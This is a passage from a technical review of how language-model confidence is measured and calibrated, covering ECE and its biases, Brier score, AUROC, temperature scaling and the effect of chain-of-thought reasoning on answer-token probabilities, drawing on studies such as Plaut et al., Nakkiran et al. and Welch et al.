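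Narrower bins can also uncover errors. Suppose the top bin contains 25 answers with a mean confidence of 0.86, of which 23 are right, and 75 with a mean of 0.98, of which 57 are right. If the bin is split at 0.9, accuracy is 0.06 above mean confidence in the lower bin and 0.22 below it in the upper bin, and the ECE rises from 0.109 to 0.124. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on a fixed set of answers, so figures from studies with different bins aren't directly comparable.

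Equal-width bins work badly for chat models because most of their answers can fall into the top bin. Kissling and colleagues instead use twenty bins with equal numbers of answers and call the resulting measure adaptive calibration error (ACE).

More bins also mean fewer answers in each, and this biases the estimate upwards for a well-calibrated model. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8, it gets exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Any other result produces a gap, and because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in different bins can't cancel. For a bin of nₘ answers with confidence p, the gap expected from chance alone is approximately

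0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/nₘ)

For a perfectly calibrated model with every confidence close to 0.8, this gives the following expected ECE with equal-count bins:

| Answers | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A perfectly calibrated model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on a thousand questions by chance. Small samples inflate the ECE of well-calibrated models much more than that of badly calibrated ones, because chance rarely reverses a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

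Researchers can use a simulation to see how much of a model's expected calibration error (ECE) could be sampling noise. They keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and recalculate the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on a sample of that size.

Another correction uses squared gaps, whose bias is easier to estimate. It subtracts the estimated bias, acc(1 − acc)/(nₘ − 1), from each bin's squared gap. In the top bin of the 200 answers, subtracting 0.0016 from 0.0225 leaves 0.0209, which reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.145. In the lowest bin, 0.0036 − 0.0126 is negative, so those twenty answers give no evidence that the model is underconfident there.

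*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) uses SmoothECE, a newer estimator that averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting answers into bins. Answers at 0.799 and 0.801 are therefore no longer separated by an arbitrary bin edge, but estimates from small samples are still noisy.

### Proper scoring rules

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 67% of questions right and always gives a confidence of 0.67 has an ECE of zero.

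Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is r, the expected score is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The expected score is lowest when p = r. Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, is also a proper scoring rule.

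The Brier score combines calibration with how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. If A is the overall accuracy and every answer in a bin has the bin's mean confidence, then

Brier = A(1 − A) + Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/n)(accₘ − A)²

For the 200 answers, the Brier score is 0.2211 + 0.0142 − 0.0207 = 0.2146. A model with the same accuracy that always gives a confidence of 0.67 would score 0.2211, slightly worse despite perfect calibration. The Brier score depends heavily on accuracy through its first term, so it is most useful for comparing confidence measures on the same set of answers.

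### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

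Of the 200 answers, 134 are right and 66 are wrong, which gives 8,844 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is in the higher bin in 4,697 pairs, and the two answers share a bin in another 2,510. If answers in the same bin are treated as tied and each tie counts as half, the AUROC is (4,697 + 1,255)/8,844 = 0.673.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, distinguish calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using a hypothetical model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 for the answers at 0.9 and by 0.8 for those at 0.8. If the model gets 70% of questions right, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is very poor, yet a confidence threshold of 0.85 would identify every mistake. A model with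 the same accuracy whose confidence was always 0.7 would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

Applying a strictly increasing function to confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order, but it can change ECE substantially. An activation study relies on how confidence varies from question to question, so poor calibration alone doesn't invalidate it, though recalibrating can still change correlations with confidence.

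### Overconfident image classifiers and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, but they show that newer, larger and more accurate networks were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and shallower network.

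Miscalibration increased with greater depth and width, with batch normalisation (a way of stabilising training), and with weaker penalties on large weights. Guo and colleagues suggest a mechanism, though they don't claim to have proved that these changes caused the increase. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident. Its confidence then rises on new images too, including those it gets wrong. In one of their training runs, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less reliable, as measured by cross-entropy on the test images.

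Their remedy is temperature scaling. Without changing the network, the researcher chooses the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out examples with known answers. With two answer options, T = 2 halves the log-odds, so a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.72 becomes 0.62. The accuracies in the two upper bins of the earlier table are close to these values, at 0.80 and 0.62.

| Network and images | ECE before | ECE after |
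|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 161-layer DenseNet, ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

More flexible methods often did worse than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the held-out data. Temperature scaling's success with a single parameter suggests that these networks' logits were mostly too large by a common factor. A single temperature cannot correct a language model that is overconfident on history and underconfident on arithmetic.

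### Why base models tend to be calibrated

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that base language models are fairly well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues studied mainly one series of pretrained models. They also looked briefly at a fine-tuned model, which Plaut and colleagues describe as quite miscalibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, its ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. These aren't strictly top-1 figures, because OpenAI's plots cover the probabilities of all four answer letters, and averaging over all four can understate the top-1 error. For example, if the top option's probability is 0.1 too high and the other three are too low by a total of 0.1, the average error is only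 0.05. The comparison is still strong evidence that post-training worsened calibration, since the questions were the same both times, but it covers only one model and one kind of test.

Pretraining rewards calibration because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. No model reaches that minimum, so Nakkiran and colleagues rely on the weaker condition that training should remove errors that are easy to correct.

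Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a recognisable group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 and raising the others in proportion would cut the average cross-entropy on those questions by

0.6 · log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats

If the model can learn this adjustment, pretraining pushes it to do so. The model doesn't need to know more answers, since it can still be wrong on 40% of the questions as long as its probabilities reflect that.

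Image classifiers also minimise cross-entropy, so the loss alone can't explain why base language models are better calibrated. A likely reason is that developers train image classifiers on the same images many times, until the networks label nearly all of them correctly. They train language models on much of the text only once or a few times, and even a perfect reader could not predict most next words with certainty. Language models therefore have less opportunity to overfit in the way Guo and colleagues describe.

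Training on rewards does not push the model to correct its probability of 0.7. As with the coin, a model rewarded only for right answers gets the highest average reward by always giving its most likely answer, so lowering that answer's probability to 0.6 would reduce the average.

This results from the reward, and developers could choose a different one. A reward based on the Brier score of the model's reported confidence would encourage calibrated reports, but it would not necessarily calibrate the probabilities of the answer tokens.

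### Fifteen chat models

The most direct evidence on top-1 probability in chat models comes from Plaut and colleagues, who tested fifteen of them. Thirteen were open models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions:

- ARC-Challenge, on school science
- HellaSwag, on plausible continuations of everyday scenes
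- MMLU, on academic and professional subjects
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- WinoGrande, on what an ambiguous word refers to

They sampled 6,000 questions from each set, or used all of them when a set was smaller, for a total of 21,407. Every model answered each question under two instructions, both of which limited the answer to a letter and a full stop and included no worked examples. There were 642,210 prompts in total.

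The models answered by greedy decoding. Plaut and colleagues searched each response for the first answer letter, such as "A.", and took the top-1 probability over the full vocabulary at that token. Reading the probability where the model gives its answer avoids the mismatch between first tokens and written answers that Wang and colleagues found. The letter came first in 87% of responses. Plaut and colleagues counted the 0.4% of responses with no detected letter as wrong and set their confidence to zero.

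They measured calibration error with ten equal-count bins, separately for each model, question set and instruction, then averaged the results for each model. Most models were clearly overconfident, with top-1 probabilities above 0.95 on answers that were right only 60% of the time. Seven of the fifteen show how the measures can come apart:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
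| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all fifteen models, but its confidence was almost useless for spotting mistakes. GPT-4o had twice the calibration error, but its confidence was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Calling GPT-4o "overconfident" is too simple, because it must also have been underconfident in some bins. With equal-sized bins, overconfidence alone cannot produce a calibration error larger than the share of wrong answers, and GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.167 while its share of wrong answers was 0.134.

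Across the fifteen models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07 (p = 0.81). Plaut and colleagues conclude that chat models should not be expected to become better calibrated as they become more capable. Fifteen models are too few to establish this, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.46, which is compatible with calibration improving substantially as accuracy rises. Training methods may also matter, since Llama 3.1 70B had less than half the calibration error of Llama 3.0 70B, although their accuracies differed by only 2.4 points.

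AUROC, in contrast, had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy (p < 0.001). They also tested whether each AUROC differed from chance, using top-1 probability and the largest raw logit separately as measures of confidence. With a threshold of p < 0.0001 to account for the number of tests, it did in 233 of 280 tests, and in 197 of 200 after they excluded the Falcon and Llama 2 models.

This correlation is less reliable than its p-value suggests because models from one family share much of their design and training, so they aren't independent samples. Accuracy also doesn't determine AUROC. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 0.16.

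AUROC also varied with the type of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.844 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.618 on WinoGrande, where Yi 34B was at chance (0.492). Validating top-1 probability on science questions therefore doesn't show that it works equally well on ambiguous sentences.

Adding five worked examples to the prompt, or multiplying the top-1 probabilities of all tokens in the response, led to the same main conclusions. However, multiplying the probabilities lowers the confidence score, which made some models underconfident instead of overconfident.

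To test whether the ranking was useful, Plaut and colleagues had the models abstain when their top-1 probability fell below a threshold. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and an abstention 0. They chose each threshold using just 20 questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 2.5 to 27.9, while GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, improved only from 59.9 to 61.4.

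Plaut and colleagues did not test base models, because many of them would not answer in the required format, so their results do not measure how much of the chat models' miscalibration came from post-training. The comparison in the GPT-4 report is better evidence of this.

### Newer models

Kissling and colleagues provide measurements on more recent open models, using 7,731 facts and a softmax over complete candidate sentences. Most models were overconfident, but within each family of models that generate text from left to right, the larger ones had smaller errors:

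| Family | Smallest model | ACE | Largest model | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 0.395 | 12B | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 0.247 | 9B | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B | 0.170 | 8B | 0.086 |
| OPT | 125M | 0.299 | 6.7B | 0.154 |

This does not necessarily conflict with Plaut and colleagues, because the comparisons are different. Models within a family differ in size but are trained in broadly similar ways, whereas models from different families can differ in both capability and training. Family clearly matters here, since Gemma 3 12B had more than twice the error of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling noise is too small to explain these gaps, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ACE of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 with about 387 facts per bin.

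The OPT models are base models, yet their errors ranged from 0.154 to 0.299. Pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee calibration for every score built from the output probabilities. A softmax over four or sixty chosen sentences is used to predict which of them is true, whereas the models learned to predict the next token. In-context learning, where a prompt includes worked examples, doesn't guarantee calibration either. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found miscalibration with all the learning methods they tested when data were scarce.

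A well-calibrated model can also give confidences that contradict each other. If one claim follows from another, it must be at least as probable. A model that gives 0.9 to "the museum is in Paris" and 0.8 to "the museum is in France" breaks this rule, but its confidences could still match its accuracy on average over many questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for such violations and found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error did not reduce these violations. Calibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient for treating a set of confidences as probabilities.

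### From tokens to meanings

A longer answer can be worded in many ways, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated confidence in its meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues ask whether base models are also calibrated over meanings, despite not being trained for it.

To measure semantic calibration, researchers sample several answers to each question at a temperature of one, and a separate language model reduces each answer to a short standard form. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the semantic confidence in Paris is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated at that level if about 70% of its majority answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right.

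Their explanation extends the argument about the probability of 0.7. If a base model is overconfident in one meaning, lowering the probability of every string with that meaning would reduce its loss. But the model produces one token at a time, so it would have to adjust the probability of its first token according to the meaning the full answer is likely to have. It can do this only if it already has an estimate of how likely it is to give each answer, though that estimate doesn't have to identify the correct one.

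Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds the easily learned improvements, and they prove only weaker versions of the steps connecting this assumption to real models. The theory also requires training to have removed calibration errors on each test set separately, because opposite errors on trivia and mathematics could cancel out over the whole training text.

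The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence. It doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which changes the objective, or when a model reasons in writing first, because the model may not be able to foresee its answer. Tests of these predictions used four question sets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Each base and instruction-tuned model answered in a word, in a sentence, and with written reasoning. Only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

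This result is evidence that base models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The top-1 probability at the first token can still differ from the model's confidence in its answer's meaning, because that probability also depends on how the model words the answer.

The theory also predicts that a semantically calibrated model's internal state at the last prompt token contains information about its distribution of answers, before the model generates any words. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning should be enough to make such a model report that distribution. Researchers could look for this information by training a probe at that position to predict semantic confidence, then checking whether the probe still works on questions where semantic confidence and top-1 probability differ.

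## Top-1 probability compared with other measures of confidence

The top-1 probability covers a single token, depends on an answer's wording, and measures what the model is likely to write, which can differ from what is likely to be correct. Other measures avoid some of these problems but usually take more work to obtain. The choice of measure matters more now that many models write out long reasoning before answering, because this changes what the probability of an answer token means.

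### How the alternatives work

Sequence probability extends the idea to answers of several tokens. It multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives the two tokens of "New Delhi" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.57. Longer answers tend to score lower, and perplexity corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities:

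perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σₗ log pₗ)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. "New Delhi" has a perplexity of 1.32, and higher values mean less confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) abbreviates maximum sequence probability to MSP, which usually stands for maximum softmax probability. The two quantities are equal only when the answer is one token long and that token is the most probable one.

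Mean token entropy averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the answer's tokens. It accounts for the probabilities of alternative tokens at each step, but still treats "USA" and "United States" as competing answers.

Agreement among samples avoids that problem. It is the share of K sampled answers that match the most common one, like the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. It needs no access to probabilities, but it is coarse, since with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1.

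Semantic entropy also uses sampled answers, but it takes every meaning into account. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the researcher calculates the entropy over the groups. Groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats, while groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 nats, although agreement is 0.7 in both cases.

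Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages −log P over the sampled answers without grouping them, so it can miss some disagreements. If each of ten answers has a probability of 0.95 given the reasoning that precedes it, the average is about 0.05 nats even when all ten answers are different.

A model can also judge its own answer. The researcher shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and calculates

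P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Kadavath and colleagues used a measure they called P(True), which is the softmax probability a model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

For stated confidence, the model writes down a number. This works with any commercial interface, but the written number hides how close the model came to writing another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recovers this information from the probabilities of the ten digits after "0.":

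c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05), for d from 0 to 9

If 9 has a probability of 0.6 and 5 has 0.4, then c is 0.79, although the model would most likely write a 9.

| Measure | Weakness of top-1 probability it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Covers only one token | None |
| Mean token entropy | Ignores the alternatives | None, but needs the full distribution |
| Agreement | Splits one answer among its wordings | K full answers |
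| Semantic entropy | Splits wordings and ignores rival meanings | K full answers and a grouping model |
| Yes/no self-judgement | Predicts text, not correctness | One more short query |
| Stated confidence | Requires access to probabilities | A few tokens |

Sampling takes more compute when models reason before answering. In Welch and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote an average of 1,373 tokens of reasoning on a set of visual mathematics problems, before answers that averaged 1.4 tokens. Ten samples per question would therefore take nearly 14,000 tokens, though they can run in parallel.

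### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence after it, because they estimate different things. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. The ideal confidence is 0.6 before it reasons, and afterwards it is close to 1 for the six successful attempts and close to 0 for the others. The probability of the answer token would be an excellent measure of confidence if reasoning moved it this way.

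Welch and colleagues found that it usually doesn't, at least in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested four open chat models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3-VL 32B, on four sets of questions:

- Oxford-IIIT Pet, on breeds of cats and dogs
- OK-VQA, on images that require outside knowledge
- MMMU-Pro-Vision, on expert-level academic subjects
- MathVista, on visual mathematics

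Welch and colleagues had each model answer both directly and after a prompt to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason without such a prompt. For the measures that require multiple samples, they took ten per question.

Their main score is the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, they discard answers from the least to the most confident and track the error rate among those that remain. A score of 1 means all the wrong answers are discarded first, 0 means confidence works no better than discarding at random, and a negative score means it works worse. Like AUROC, the ratio measures discrimination, not calibration.

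Each cell below gives three scores for Qwen3-VL-8B: without reasoning, with prompted reasoning, and for the version trained to reason.

| Measure | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 / 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.22 / 0.01 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 / 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.18 / −0.05 |
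| Mean token entropy | 0.74 / 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.51 / 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.17 / −0.06 |
| Monte Carlo entropy | 0.65 / 0.19 / −0.06 | 0.52 / 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.28 / 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo entropy, corrected for length | 0.63 / 0.15 / −0.09 | 0.49 / 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.18 / −0.05 |
| Yes/no self-judgement | 0.71 / 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.38 / 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.56 / 0.29 |
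| Agreement | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.68 / 0.77 |

Sequence probability scored lower with prompted reasoning than with direct answers for all four models on all four question sets. On MathVista, the score fell for Qwen3-VL-8B even though prompted reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%. The version trained to reason was right 80.3% of the time, but its sequence probability barely helped identify its errors. The MMMU-Pro results are the most relevant to top-1 probability because the answers are a single token. On that set, the score dropped from 0.45 to 0.12 with prompted reasoning, but only to 0.36 in the version trained to reason.

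Agreement improved in twelve of the sixteen comparisons. All four declines were on pet breeds, where Qwen3-VL-8B's score halved, so Welch and colleagues are too generous in describing agreement as reliable on every dataset. Yes/no self-judgement gave mixed results, which are also harder to interpret because the prompt for reasoning made the model reason about its confidence as well as its answer.

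Calibration changed in a similar way. The expected calibration error (ECE) of sequence probability got worse in thirteen of the sixteen comparisons, rising from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3 9B on MathVista, while the ECE of agreement improved in all sixteen.

### Why reasoning makes the answer predictable

Welch and colleagues argue that reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes it. In one of their examples the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the reasoning converges on 3. By the time the model reaches its answer, "3" is the obvious continuation of its own text, so the token's probability is high. They call this implicit answer conditioning. If Δ is the rise in confidence that reasoning causes, their claim is

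average Δ for right answers ≈ average Δ for wrong answers

Adding the same amount to every score keeps the order. An equal average rise therefore damages the ranking only if the rise varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, or pushes the scores so close to 1 that tiny differences decide the order.

To track how confidence rises during reasoning, Welch and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning on MathVista at successive tokens and measured the probability of its eventual answer at each point. This probability grew at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Confidence also rose with the number of times the reasoning mentioned the answer, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the increase. In another test, on 200 questions, they asked the model to reason and answer again with its previous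 attempt in context. After one round, the log-probability of the answer was close to zero, meaning the model was nearly certain.

The masking tests are the strongest evidence because they change the reasoning directly. Welch and colleagues replaced every exact mention of the model's answer in the reasoning with a mask, then measured the probability of the same answer again. Accuracy cannot change in this test, since the answer is fixed. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen reasoning tokens. On OK-VQA they used the 3,900 questions whose reasoning mentioned the answer. These are the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B:

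| Condition | OK-VQA, sequence probability | OK-VQA, token entropy | MathVista, sequence probability | MathVista, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.115 | 0.075 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | 0.137 | −0.032 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered 94% of the loss for sequence probability, while random masking recovered 19%. This is good evidence that explicit mentions of the answer cause most of the problem there. On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only 21%. Reasoning can determine an answer without stating it, as "12 divided by 4" does, so the smaller recovery is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Random masking made the MathVista scores worse, probably because it removed steps needed for the calculation.

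### Text-only reasoning models

Results for text-only models agree in part, but most of them concern other measures. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, agreement, and the plain average of the two, but not the probability of the answer tokens. These are their AUROCs:

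| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Average of both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Agreement was informative and improved with more samples, which fits Welch and colleagues' results. On average it scored lower than stated confidence, and averaging the two measures with only two samples worked better than using either measure with eight. The pattern varied by task, and on law questions with eight samples, agreement scored higher than stated confidence (0.668 versus 0.594).

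Del and colleagues also found that agreement was weaker after long reasoning than after short answers in gpt-oss-20b, whereas Welch and colleagues usually found the opposite. Both results can be right because Del and colleagues gave both conditions the same token budget, which presumably allowed many more short answers than long ones, while Welch and colleagues took ten samples in each condition.

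The findings on calibration also appear to conflict, but reasoning can improve calibration and still leave a large error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that confidence based on sampled meanings was not reliably calibrated when text-only models reasoned first. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement, but the ECE of agreement with prompted reasoning still ranged from 0.10 to 0.54 in their tests.

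Token probabilities can still be useful after reasoning if the tokens describe how sure the model is, because the reasoning doesn't determine those tokens in the way it determines the answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that calibration training raised the AUROC of the weighted average of confidence digits from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of questions.

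Studies don't always give enough detail to compare such results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that some papers don't state the prompt or the position at which they score the answer token.

### Sudden jumps in answer probability

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide the closest text-only test of Welch and colleagues' explanation. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut off each piece of reasoning after each sentence in turn and added text that forced an immediate answer. They measured confidence as the top-1 probability of the next token, and kept only cases where the model failed without reasoning and the full reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5.

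Most of the rise in confidence usually happened at one sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, most normalised values were close to either the level without reasoning or the final level. Across 3,119 pieces of reasoning, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump is unlikely to be an artefact of the selection rule, because the rule guarantees a large total rise but doesn't require most of it to happen at one sentence.

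Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models often settled on other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned them. A high top-1 probability partway through reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its answer.

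They also tested whether the text after the boundary matters, by adding or subtracting small amounts from numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left the answer intact in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%.

Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later reasoning has little or no effect on the answer is too strong. The comparison is also uneven, because when they changed the earlier numbers, they deleted everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text that might have corrected the changes.

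These results support Welch and colleagues' account of when the answer becomes predictable, but they don't show that the answer's probability is poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Scalena and colleagues deliberately tracked the model's final answer whether or not it was correct. They also trained small probes to recognise from activations whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. Stopping the reasoning when the probe detected a final answer saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. An activation that marked only the move between these stages would correlate strongly with top-1 probability across the sentences of a solution, without indicating whether the solution was right.

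### Token confidence and the length of reasoning

Some methods measure confidence over the reasoning itself. DeepConf, which selects among several sampled solutions, uses the twenty most probable tokens at each position:

token confidence = −(1/20) Σ log pⱼ, for the twenty most probable tokens

DeepConf defines token confidence as the negative mean log-probability of the twenty most likely tokens. It is high when the distribution is peaked, because the other nineteen tokens then have very negative log-probabilities. If the top token has probability 0.98 and the others 0.001 each, token confidence is 6.6, compared with 3.0 if all twenty have probability 0.05. DeepConf averages this score over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the confidence of the whole solution.

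Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested that score on 8,000 solutions to 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot affect them:

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter solutions ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
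| DeepConf with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of solution length, then calculated AUROC from the residuals. Both results are indistinguishable from chance. The interval for MATH500 is wide (0.372 to 0.607) because only 31 problems had both right and wrong solutions, so the test could have missed a modest signal.

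The DeepConf score depends on length partly because the lowest value in a long, slowly drifting series tends to be lower than in a short one. Within individual MATH500 solutions, the score fell by 0.74 as the measured portion grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removed the slow drift, the score fell by only 0.15.

Another, less damaging explanation for some of the overlap is that an unsure model may recheck its work, which would make its solution longer and its token probabilities lower. Controlling for length would then also remove real information about uncertainty. Mallappa's result therefore shows that the DeepConf score added nothing detectable to length in this model, but not that length causes all the variation in confidence. DeepConf's published gains came from much larger models on harder problems. The audit also provides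 little evidence about top-1 probability at the answer token, which is not a minimum over thousands of positions.

### Stated confidence and answer probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the confidence a model states reflects the probability it gives its answer. The tests covered 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The paper compared this rating with the answer's softmax probability over the listed options.

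The average correlation between stated confidence and answer probability across individual questions was 0.135, which means that one score accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other. Averaging both scores for each combination of model, task and prompt before correlating them gave 0.483. Much of that increase arises because instruction-tuned models score higher than base models on both measures. Within each type, the correlation of averages was only 0.26 for base models and about zero for instruction-tuned models. Reporting only the averages would therefore greatly overstate how well stated confidence tracks answer probability from one question to the next.

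Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation between stated confidence and probability to how little the scores vary, since instruction-tuned models tend to give high ratings and probabilities close to 1. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher question-level correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118, p = 0.054), but their stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191.

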